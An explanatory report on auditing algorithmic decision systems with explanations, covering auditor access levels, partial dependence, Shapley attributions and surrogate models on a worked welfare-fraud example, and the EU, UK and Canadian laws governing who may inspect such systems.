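# Explainability for auditing large-scale decision systems: who audits, with what access, and what the audit can establish

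## What an explanation-based audit is

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, employers to sort job applications, welfare offices to choose which claims to investigate, and courts to help decide bail. An audit systematically checks whether such a system meets a stated standard or matches a claim made about it. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read, so auditors increasingly work from explanations, which are simplified accounts of how a model turns facts about a person into a score. In an explanation-based audit, at least part of the verdict depends on such explanations.

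A decision system is a model together with the data, thresholds, staff and rules that turn its output into decisions about many people. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system, and the auditor examines the operator. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who appoints them: internal auditors come from the operator's own staff, external auditors work for the operator under contract, and third-party auditors (regulators, journalists, non-profits) have no obligations to the operator. Because independence matters, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call a product team's check of its own product an "evaluation" rather than an audit.

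According to *Data Patching* (2026), an audit needs an object to examine, a way to observe how inputs relate to outputs, and a standard. People most often leave out the standard. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes the auditor's job as weighing evidence against a specified claim, within a stated scope and by stated criteria. An auditor therefore can't answer "Is this model fair?" until someone specifies the claim, scope and criteria.

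### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends heavily on what they have access to. The usual terms for types of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) extended them. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs, for example by entering a made-up application and getting back a score. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model itself, including its parameters and internal calculations, such as the number by which it multiplies an applicant's income. Outside-the-box access covers the material surrounding the model, such as training data, code, documentation, logs and outcome records. An example of an outcome record is a list of everyone the system flagged last year, with what investigators then found.

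Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. An auditor who also has the model's parameters can inspect every component. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats outside-the-box access separately, rather than as a higher level of access, because an auditor may have the whole training set but be unable to query the model, or the reverse.

"Grey-box" access covers a range of partial access between black-box and white-box, and small differences within that range can change what an auditor finds. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) distinguishes auditors who see only decisions from those who see scores. Suppose an operator flags everyone who scores 0.60 or more, and a recent change of address raises one applicant's score from 0.31 to 0.58. An auditor who sees scores would detect this large effect, but one who sees only decisions would not, because both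 scores are below the threshold.

The term "white-box" has no settled meaning. *Sequential Fairness Auditing* notes that some people use it when the auditor sees the model's raw output before its conversion into a probability, but none of its parameters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as white-box, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as outside the box. The forensics paper defines access by the artefacts an investigator obtains, not by the investigator's job, which is useful because "the auditors had white-box access" means little without a list of what they received. Job and access do tend to be related. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams may see everything while outside researchers can often only query the system, though legal powers can change that. Auditors can also be short of data and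 computing power, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats as resources an audit needs alongside access.

Full access does not make a model intelligible. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (PHG Foundation, 2020) points out that "black box" can mean either a model whose workings the observer cannot see or one whose workings are visible but mean nothing to a human reader. Explanations are meant for the second kind, which access alone does not make understandable. For example, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, built a model of mortality risk from a survey of 14,407 people. The model has 6,765 decision trees, each up to four yes-or-no questions deep, for a total of up to about 100,000 questions. An auditor could print every question and still understand little about how the model estimates risk.

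### Global and local explanations

A local explanation describes why the model gave one person one result. It may be a feature attribution, which measures how much each input contributed to the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision ("with two more years at the same address, the office would not have flagged this claim"). A global explanation summarises how the model behaves over a whole population. *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, characterises global methods as descriptions of average behaviour. Averages can hide individual differences, and Lundberg and colleagues found inputs that had low importance across the population but mattered enormously for a few individuals. An auditor who wants to know how a system treats thousands of people will mostly need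 global explanations, although these can miss such effects.

A second division is between post-hoc explanations and interpretable models. A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that people cannot read directly. An interpretable model is simple enough that people can read its rules or curves directly. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies, treats the two under separate headings.

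Regulators have not agreed on a definition of explainability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD's principles concern whether the people affected can understand how the system arrived at an outcome. An explanation that satisfies a refused applicant may still describe the model poorly, and an audit needs an accurate description. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does; the US standards institute NIST (2021) has a similar principle called "explanation accuracy".

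### Four global methods on one example

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 applicants, 200 in group A and 800 in group B. Its model flags everyone who moved home in the past year for investigation, and nobody else. In group A 30% moved, and in group B 10% did, so the model flags 60 people in A and 80 in B, 140 in all. The model also takes each applicant's group as an input but doesn't use it. An auditor who knows none of this wants to find out whether group membership affects the score, which is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise.

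**Partial dependence.** The auditor changes one input for everyone and averages the scores. In symbols, for a value $v$ of the chosen input,

$$\hat{f}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, c_i)$$

where $f$ is the model, $n$ the number of people and $c_i$ everything else on person $i$'s record. So the auditor sets the group to A on all 1,000 records, leaves the rest alone, runs the model and takes the average. It is 0.14, because the same 140 people have still moved. Setting the group to B gives 0.14 again. Setting "moved in the past year" to yes for everyone gives 1, and setting it to no gives 0.

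This takes black-box access and a batch of realistic records to alter. Old logs alone are not enough, because they contain no scores for the altered records. The textbook's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* describes two problems. If an input raises the score for half the population and lowers it for the other half, the average can be flat, so the input appears to have no effect. And when inputs are correlated, the method creates very unlikely people, such as someone two metres tall who weighs under 50 kilograms. The chapter also notes that the result is causal for the model but not necessarily for the world. Here it shows that moving home causes a flag, but not whether people who move are more often ineligible.

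**Aggregated feature attributions.** The auditor computes a local explanation for every person and combines them. Lundberg and colleagues use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals a person's inputs one at a time, and records how much each input shifts the expected output. It repeats this for every possible order of inputs and averages the shifts. An applicant in group A who moved has a score of 1, which is 0.86 above the average of 0.14. The calculation attributes all 0.86 to the move and none to the group. The auditor then averages the size of each input's attributions over all 1,000 people to get a global ranking, which has the move at the top and the group at zero.

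The "expected output" depends on what the auditor assumes about the inputs not yet revealed. Suppose the first thing revealed is that the applicant belongs to A. An auditor who assumes that the other inputs follow their frequencies in the whole population still expects a score of 0.14. An auditor who uses the frequencies within group A expects 0.30, because 30% of that group moved. Averaged over the two possible orders, the within-group convention credits group membership with 0.08 and the move with 0.78, even though the model ignores group membership. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but only the whole-population convention, which treats the inputs as independent, bears on whether the model uses the group, and a report of attributions is hard to interpret if it doesn't state the convention. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes mathematically how correlated inputs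 also make rankings of this kind unreliable.

The access required depends on the version. Model-agnostic versions estimate the values by running the model many times, so they need only black-box access and some background records. But Lundberg and colleagues report that low-variance estimates for one kidney-disease dataset of 10,745 hospital visits take almost two days of processor time. Their exact method is far faster, but it needs white-box access because it uses the structure of the trees.

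**Surrogate models.** A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one and interpreted in its place. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes three steps. The first is training the complex model, which the operator has already done. Second, the auditor obtains that model's predictions for a dataset. Third, the auditor trains an interpretable model to reproduce those predictions rather than to predict the real outcomes. In the benefits office, a decision tree with a single question, "moved in the past year?", reproduces all 1,000 scores.

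An auditor can fit a surrogate using black-box access or just a log of past inputs and scores. The usual measure of fidelity is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. For the one-question tree, it is 1. If the auditor's records omit the date of the last move, the best available surrogate predicts 0.30 for everyone in A and 0.10 for everyone in B, which looks like a model that scores people by group. Its R-squared is about 0.05, so the auditor should discard it. Intermediate values are harder to interpret because nobody has established how high R-squared needs to be, and a surrogate can match the model closely for most of the population but be badly wrong for a minority.

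**The readable curves of an interpretable model.** Some models compute a score by adding up one contribution per input. Each contribution is given by a curve (risk against age, for instance) or a short table of points, which the auditor can read directly. If the benefits office had such a model, the table would show one point for a move in the past year, no points for belonging to either group, and a flagging threshold of one point. The auditor needs white-box access, but for a model this small that can mean a single printed page. Fidelity is not a concern because the auditor reads the model itself.

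However, a readable model can still be wrong about the world. Lundberg and colleagues simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship less linear, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant inputs. An auditor who reported those weights would be describing the model correctly, but would be wrong to treat those inputs as causes of death.

### The same explanation, different verdicts

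With the independence convention for attributions, all four methods correctly show that group membership has no effect on the score. Yet the model flags 30% of group A and 10% of group B. An explanation describes how the model maps inputs to scores, but the flag rates also depend on who has which inputs. Moving home is a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. It is a weak proxy, since 80 of the 140 people flagged belong to group B.

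Auditors can apply attribution to the gap between the groups' rates. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) defines attributions that add up to this gap, which in the benefits office would assign all 20 percentage points to the move. In the paper's experiment, retraining a model to suppress the influence of sex reduced the attribution for sex to zero but raised those for marital status and relationship, because the model had switched to proxies. The total matters more than any single attribution because such a manipulation can shift the gap from one input to another, but the sum cannot fall unless the model treats the groups more equally.

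Even a perfect explanation of the gap's source does not show whether the office has a good reason for it. That depends on whether people who moved are more often ineligible, and no explanation of the model contains that information. The table gives two invented sets of outcomes. The model, its flags and every explanation of it are the same in both.

| | Movers are often ineligible | Moving is uninformative |
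|---|---|---|
| Ineligible among those flagged | A: 42 of 60; B: 56 of 80 | A: 3 of 60; B: 4 of 80 |
| Ineligible among those not flagged | A: 7 of 140; B: 36 of 720 | A: 7 of 140; B: 36 of 720 |
| Eligible people whom the model flags | A: 18 of 151 (12%); B: 24 of 708 (3%) | A: 57 of 190 (30%); B: 76 of 760 (10%) |

If moving is unrelated to eligibility, 5% of applicants are ineligible whether they moved or not, and the office has no good reason to investigate group A at three times the rate of group B. If movers are often ineligible, a flag is right 70% of the time in both groups, and the office has at least a partial defence. Even then, an eligible person in A is about three and a half times as likely to be investigated as an eligible person in B. Real offices also tend to lack the data in the middle row, because they investigate mainly the people they flag and never learn whether the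 rest were eligible.

### The claims an audit may try to establish

The example pulls apart six claims that the single word "biased" tends to run together.

Explanations come closest to showing that *the model uses an input*. An auditor can prove this without seeing inside the model by finding two applications that differ only in the date of the last move and get different scores. Proving that a model does not use an input is much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. With white-box access, an auditor can search the model for the input, but even if the input is absent, the model may still use proxies for it.

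The claim that *changing the input changes the score* concerns the size and direction of an effect, and it has to specify for whom, because opposite effects can cancel in an average. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests it one applicant at a time. The procedure scores an application, neutralises a list of suspected proxies, scores it again and reports any change, which takes two queries per decision. A reported change is real by construction, but a clean result is weaker evidence because the test misses any proxy not on the list.

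An auditor can establish that *the model flags one group more often than another* from decisions and group labels alone, without any explanation. The auditor must still choose how to measure the difference. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) explains that the four-fifths rule, a first screen in US employment law, uses the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable outcomes. If "not flagged" counts as favourable, the rates are 70% for group A and 90% for group B, and their ratio of 0.78 is just below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Comparing the flag rates instead, 30% and 10%, gives a ratio of three to one.

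The claim that *the model's errors fall more heavily on one group* is about outcomes, so testing it requires outcome records, which auditors can get only through outside-the-box access or from an independent source. *Access Denied* (2025) reports that auditors have serious trouble getting enough good data. The claim must also specify the type of error. In the table's first scenario, 30% of flags are mistaken in both groups, but the share of eligible people who are flagged differs greatly between the groups.

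Whether *the difference is unjustified or unlawful* is partly a legal question. US law uses the term disparate impact for a rule that is neutral in form but disadvantages one group more than another. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps by which US courts generally handle such cases. The plaintiff shows the disparity, the defendant may answer that the practice serves a business necessity, and the plaintiff must then produce an alternative that would serve the same goal with less disparity. EU law calls this indirect discrimination and, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), allows it where a legitimate aim justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) notes that direct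 discrimination cannot be justified, apart from narrow exceptions. In such cases, an explanation can help to show whether the model uses group membership itself, and it can identify the input for which a plaintiff should seek a substitute. It cannot show that the substitute would catch as many ineligible claims, so somebody has to build the alternative and test it on real outcomes.

An explanation-based audit is worth little unless the auditor examined the system that is actually deployed. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) observes that explanation methods that only query a model cannot detect when the operator has supplied a different model from the one in use. Even without deceit, *Data Patching* notes, findings may lapse when an operator updates or reconfigures a system. The change may also be outside the model. If the benefits office adds a second rule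 for flagging claims, or tells staff to ignore flags on applicants over 65, an explanation of the model may still have perfect fidelity while the pattern of investigations shifts. To detect such changes, an auditor needs version records and decision logs from the live system.

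## Who may audit, and what the law lets them see

The operator owns the decision logs and version records that show which system is live, and usually the model and the outcome data too. An outsider can get access through a legal power, through a court, or with the operator's agreement, depending on who the outsider is. A regulator can demand training data that a refused applicant will never see, while the applicant may have a right to an explanation that no journalist has. Statutes and judgments are good evidence of what an auditor may ask for but weaker evidence of what auditors receive, since a regulator may never use a power and an operator may fight a request for years.

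### Public authorities

The EU's AI Act (2024) has unusually detailed rules on access. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a city buys a fraud model from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the city is the deployer. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of them, including systems that assess creditworthiness, filter job applications or evaluate claims for public benefits.

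National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks toy safety, enforce these duties. The European Commission's *Article 74* (consolidated text as of July 2026) sets out their powers. Providers must give them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. An authority can get the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks that outside-the-box access to the provider's data and documentation allows, or found them insufficient.

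Even then, an auditor may need the model's parameters rather than its source code. The code behind the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues could be a few lines that call a standard program, with its 6,765 trees stored in a separate parameter file. Article 74 does not mention parameters, but Annex VII lets the certification bodies that examine some systems before sale inspect the trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort. Among the systems in Annex III, however, only biometric ones can require a certification body, so Annex VII does not help with a loan or welfare model. An authority could still argue that parameters are part of the documentation, or use its general power under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to demand technical information.

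The duty to open up datasets also leaves out outcome records, because it falls on the provider and covers data from the system's development, while the operator holds the records of whom it investigated and what it found. For these, an authority must again rely on the 2019 regulation, which lets it demand relevant data, inspect premises unannounced, and obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 allows the inspection and sampling to be done remotely, which would seem to let a regulator submit invented applications to a decision system without warning the operator.

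Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get access less directly, through the market surveillance authority. Under Article 77 they can ask it for any documentation that the Act requires, and it must obtain the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether discrimination has occurred, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

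Little of this is in use yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. For Annex III systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

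The access powers in Article 74 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But both depend on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An operator could argue that neither article covers any system until then. The obvious reply is that the legislators postponed three named sections and left these articles alone. The operator has the stronger argument on source code, because an authority may request code only to check compliance with requirements that do not yet bind anyone. The question seems more open for explanations.

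The exemption for existing systems may matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could keep an unchanged 2026 credit model outside these rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Operators often retrain their models, so the exemption's reach will depend heavily on whether retraining counts as a significant change of design.

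The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, stronger powers over a narrower set of systems. These are systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, with some exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms. Few welfare or bail models fall into either group. The office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, require it to keep data, question its staff during an inspection and appoint independent auditors. A company that resists an inspection or a formal information order risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

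For now, the most useful EU law for auditing decisions about loans, jobs and benefits is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It lets a national data protection authority obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for its tasks. This can include a model, training data and logs, whether or not the system is high-risk. The authority can use this power only to oversee the lawful processing of personal data, which overlaps with discrimination law but doesn't cover all of it.

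### Financial supervisors

When a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, Article 74 normally makes its financial supervisor the market surveillance authority. Supervisors already examine banks' records and models, so they are likely to be the first authorities with both the necessary powers and established procedures for using those powers.

Supervisors mostly ask for explainability indirectly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, giving their own views in a 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, found that only a few national authorities had specific guidelines on managing model risk, and that many of these guidelines never mentioned explainability but implied it through other requirements. Boards must understand a model well enough to challenge it, its documentation must set out its theory, assumptions and limits, and people who did not build it must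 judge whether it is sound. Supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain any model they use for critical activities. The requirements become stricter as a model becomes riskier, and complexity counts as a risk, so they are strictest for the models least able to meet them.

Guidance for insurers is more direct. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggested in 2025 that insurers might deploy a complex system only with explanation tools such as Shapley values, and consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. It also expected auditors and supervisors to need fuller technical information than policyholders.

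Much of the difficulty comes from suppliers. In a British survey that the paper cites, half of the responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. A supplier may refuse to explain a proprietary model even to the independent validator that the bank must engage. Regulators differ in how they handle this. US guidance let banks rely more on testing how outputs respond to changed inputs and on comparison with other models, and Japan's accepted validation based on the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that does not fully understand a supplier's model must treat it as unfit for purpose. The Emirati rule gives suppliers a reason to explain their models, but it may also keep banks from using some accurate ones.

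Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let firms use some models that fall short of the explainability standard, provided that the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, firms would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. Regulators could restrict models that set a bank's minimum capital to certain kinds of exposure, or limit how far they may lower the requirement. The proposal's weak point is the evidence of performance. Like the benefits office, a lender lacks outcomes for part of its population, the applicants it refused, so a model can look clearly better on the available records while being wrong about those applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also concede that supervisors will have to train their own staff to understand the explanations firms submit.

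Canada has chosen broad principles. *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by the federal financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. It applies to every type of model and, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, prohibits none. After firms asked for more detail on explainability, OSFI added guidance on it for each stage of a model's life, with expectations that vary with the institution's size, complexity and risk. The guideline gives outsiders no access, but it will help audits by requiring banks to produce and keep documents that a supervisor can later request.

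### Platforms and vetted researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) gives regulators and researchers more access than the AI Act does, but only in one industry. Its strongest provisions cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, the European Commission or the national regulator in the company's home country can demand the data needed to check compliance and require the company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems. Article 72 adds a power to order access to databases and algorithms, and the AI Office's new powers closely follow its wording.

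Researchers can apply for data that the platform does not publish. The regulator in the platform's home country vets them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, including effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, or the measures platforms take against those risks. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. If it does, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

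This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. A separate provision lets researchers use data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

Researchers have no equivalent right to examine a bank's or a benefits office's system. They mostly depend on the operator's cooperation or on tests from outside, for example with invented job applicants. Operators' terms of use often forbid fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that researchers who break such terms to test job sites for discrimination do not commit a crime under the main federal computer-hacking law. However, operators can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

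### Affected people and their lawyers

The leading EU case on explanations began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and gave her a score that indicated very good credit. It claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

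An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered that the company had met its duty. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to specify what the company owed her. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The company should also supply scores calculated with the same rule for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation. For a formula that can be written down like this, the list comes close to white-box access plus a sample of outputs.

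In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, though a different one from the expert's. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which data it used and contest the result. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complex model does not excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The national court must still settle the dispute, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

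The words "actually applied" in effect make fidelity a legal requirement. Dun & Bradstreet's account did not match the refusal, and the Court held that the company must explain how it reached the result behind that refusal. The Court did not give CK a general right to the comparison scores she could have used to test the explanation herself.

Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. A company need not reveal the secret directly to the person, but it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would contain other people's personal data. The authority or judge may therefore be the only outsider able to check the explanation, and will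 often need an expert to do it.

The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had already widened that category in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated producing a credit score as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The category would probably still exclude a decision to open an investigation if a caseworker gives real thought to the flag first.

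Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to reach such cases. It lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right covers most Annex III systems, even when a human takes the decision, as long as the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and legislators can make exceptions. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Under Article 85, reproduced in *Remedies and penalties*, anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to the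 market surveillance authority, which has better access, and so prompt it to look.

UK law has moved away from the EU's. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction on solely automated decisions with a broader permission. Operators may now make significant decisions by machine on most of the legal grounds in data protection law. They must inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain where a decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, and none of these rules applies if a human was meaningfully involved. People can still ask about the logic of an automated decision, but UK courts need not follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the EU court decided it after Brexit. The one gain for auditors is that the data protection regulator can now require an operator to commission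 a report from an approved expert.

All of these rights produce local explanations. In the benefits office described earlier, a flagged applicant could learn that they would not have been flagged if they hadn't recently moved. That explanation is accurate, intelligible and perhaps all the law requires, but it doesn't show that the office flags 30% of one group and 10% of another. A lawyer could collect explanations from many clients and look for a pattern, but people who seek legal help are not a random sample of applicants. To prove a difference in rates, the lawyer needs the operator's records, usually through disclosure in a lawsuit or with a regulator's help.

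### Journalists

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request records that a public body holds. They generally do not apply to private companies, so a journalist can use them to get records from a welfare office but not from a bank. They also cover only existing records, so an office has no duty to run its model on a journalist's invented applicants or to calculate new flag rates. Requesters typically receive outside-the-box material, such as manuals, contracts and internal evaluations.

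In 2024, after a request from the legal charity Public Law Project, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions released an internal fairness analysis of a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. Officials had found statistically significant disparities between groups. The release showed that the department knew of a problem, but outsiders could not repeat the analysis without the model and data. In Rotterdam, the city disclosed its welfare-fraud model itself, so journalists could analyse it. More often, public bodies invoke exemptions for commercial interests or law enforcement, and a city that rents a supplier's software may not hold the model.

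### Evaluators admitted by contract

An operator can also agree to give auditors access that no law requires, as the lender Upstart did when it let a law firm examine its lending model. Developers of general-purpose AI have gone furthest, and in October and November 2026 some gave outside evaluators access similar to their own staff's but limited what the evaluators could publish. A contract might let the company redact confidential information or delay a report. Even a few redactions can matter, because readers who cannot see the evidence behind a finding have to take it partly on trust. Evaluators are also in a weaker position than bank supervisors, who have a legal right to examine a bank, because a company can decline to renew an evaluator's contract.

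### The dispute over secrecy

Operators have a reasonable case for restricting access. A scoring model can be expensive to build and easy to copy. Suppose that a lender's score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs:

$$s = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{20}x_{20}$$

There are 21 unknown numbers, so anyone who can submit 21 suitably chosen applications and see the exact scores can solve for all of them and copy the whole model with only black-box access. More complex models need far more queries, but the example shows why operators worry about giving out explanations and test access as well as source code.

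The legal definition of a trade secret is narrower than many claims of secrecy. Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A welfare office has no competitors, so it will struggle to show that its own rules have commercial value, although its software supplier may succeed. Courts also weigh how secrecy harms the people affected. In 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a constitutional claim against their school district, which rated them with a supplier's secret formula and could dismiss them based on the ratings. The teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct.

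Personal data raises a different problem, because training data and outcome records describe thousands of people who never agreed to an audit. The problem is greatest for sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which discrimination audits need most. The European Parliament and Council now let providers and deployers process this data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access it. An operator's own staff can use this provision to compare flag rates by ethnicity, but it gives the operator no basis for sharing the records with an outside auditor.

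Operators' third concern is security. Cheats could learn from a leaked fraud-detection model which answers to avoid, and an attacker with a stolen copy can experiment unnoticed. This is a strong argument against publishing a model but a much weaker one against showing it to a few auditors, so most replies to the operators are about the conditions of access. Casper and colleagues, who argue for white-box audits, propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to go with them.

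One such safeguard is a secure room, physical or virtual, where auditors can analyse data but not copy it out. The EU's rules for platform researchers provide for this. Another is a duty of confidentiality, such as the professional secrecy that staff of EU data protection authorities owe even after they leave. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU courts can restrict who sees documents, close hearings and publish redacted judgments, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer must keep access. This access rule would have helped CK, because when only the judge sees a formula, nobody who sees it has a reason to look for mistakes. Confidentiality also means that the public gets the auditor's conclusion with only part of the evidence.

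The operator can also run tests that the auditor specifies. The auditor might ask the benefits office to set "moved in the past year" to no on all 1,000 records, run the model again and report the average score for each group. The office discloses only these averages and keeps the model and the records, including any data on ethnicity. But a dishonest office could run a different model or invent the numbers. An auditor can reduce this risk by collecting real decisions from another source, such as letters that applicants received, and requiring the tested model to reproduce them. A substitute would then have to match the real system on cases that the operator could not predict. This check can catch a crude substitute, but a model that reproduces 50 letters could still differ from the real one on thousands of other decisions.

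The table leaves out audits that companies must commission themselves, as New York City requires for some hiring tools and the EU for large platforms.

| Auditor | Legal basis | Access | Typical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (EU) | AI Act, Article 74; 2019 market surveillance regulation | Documentation and development data; source code as a last resort | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028; many older systems stay exempt |
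| AI Office (EU) | AI Act, Article 75a | Access to the system, explanations, inspections | Covers few systems that decide on loans, benefits or bail |
| Equality body (EU) | AI Act, Article 77 | Documentation through the market surveillance authority; tests on request | Depends on another authority and on the same delayed rules |
| Data protection authority (EU) | GDPR, Article 58 | Personal data and all information necessary for its tasks | Remit limited to data protection; operators contest orders in court |
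| Financial supervisor | Banking and insurance law; guidelines such as Canada's E-23 | Firms' model documentation, validation reports and records | Suppliers who won't explain their models; shortage of trained staff |
| Vetted researcher (EU) | Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Non-public data from very large platforms | Platforms only; requests to narrow access on security or secrecy grounds |
| Affected person or lawyer (EU) | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of one decision | No data on other people; often no means of checking the explanation |
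| Journalist | Freedom-of-information law | Existing records of public bodies, rarely the model | Commercial and law-enforcement exemptions; private companies out of reach |
| Evaluator under contract | Agreement with the company | Whatever the contract grants, up to staff-like access | Redactions, delays, and a company free to end the arrangement |

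## What can be proved about auditing with explanations

A right of access determines what an auditor may ask for, but whether the answers can support a verdict is partly a mathematical question. Since about 2021, researchers have proved a number of theorems about it. A theorem applies to every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has tested, so an auditor who wants to rely on one has to check whether the assumptions fit the system being audited.

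### When one explanation is enough

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, proved the most encouraging result. Their auditor suspects that a hidden model relies on a particular input, such as a postcode that could be a proxy for ethnicity. The auditor submits applications one at a time, and the operator returns a decision and an explanation for each. Yadav and colleagues assume that the operator answers truthfully and that the auditor knows the model's general form, such as a weighted sum, but none of its parameters.

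The auditor tests the model for feature sensitivity, in this example to postcode. Two applications that are identical except for the postcode are a responsive pair if the model decides them differently. A model with at least one responsive pair is sensitive to postcode, and its degree of sensitivity is the share of all pairs differing only in postcode that are responsive. Query complexity is the number of queries the auditor makes before giving a verdict. The auditor must answer "no" whenever there are no responsive pairs, and "yes" with high probability when their share exceeds a level chosen beforehand. The verdict carries no guarantee for models in between.

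Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs until one is responsive. If 1% of pairs are responsive, the probability that none of $n$ random pairs is responsive is $0.99^n$, so the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

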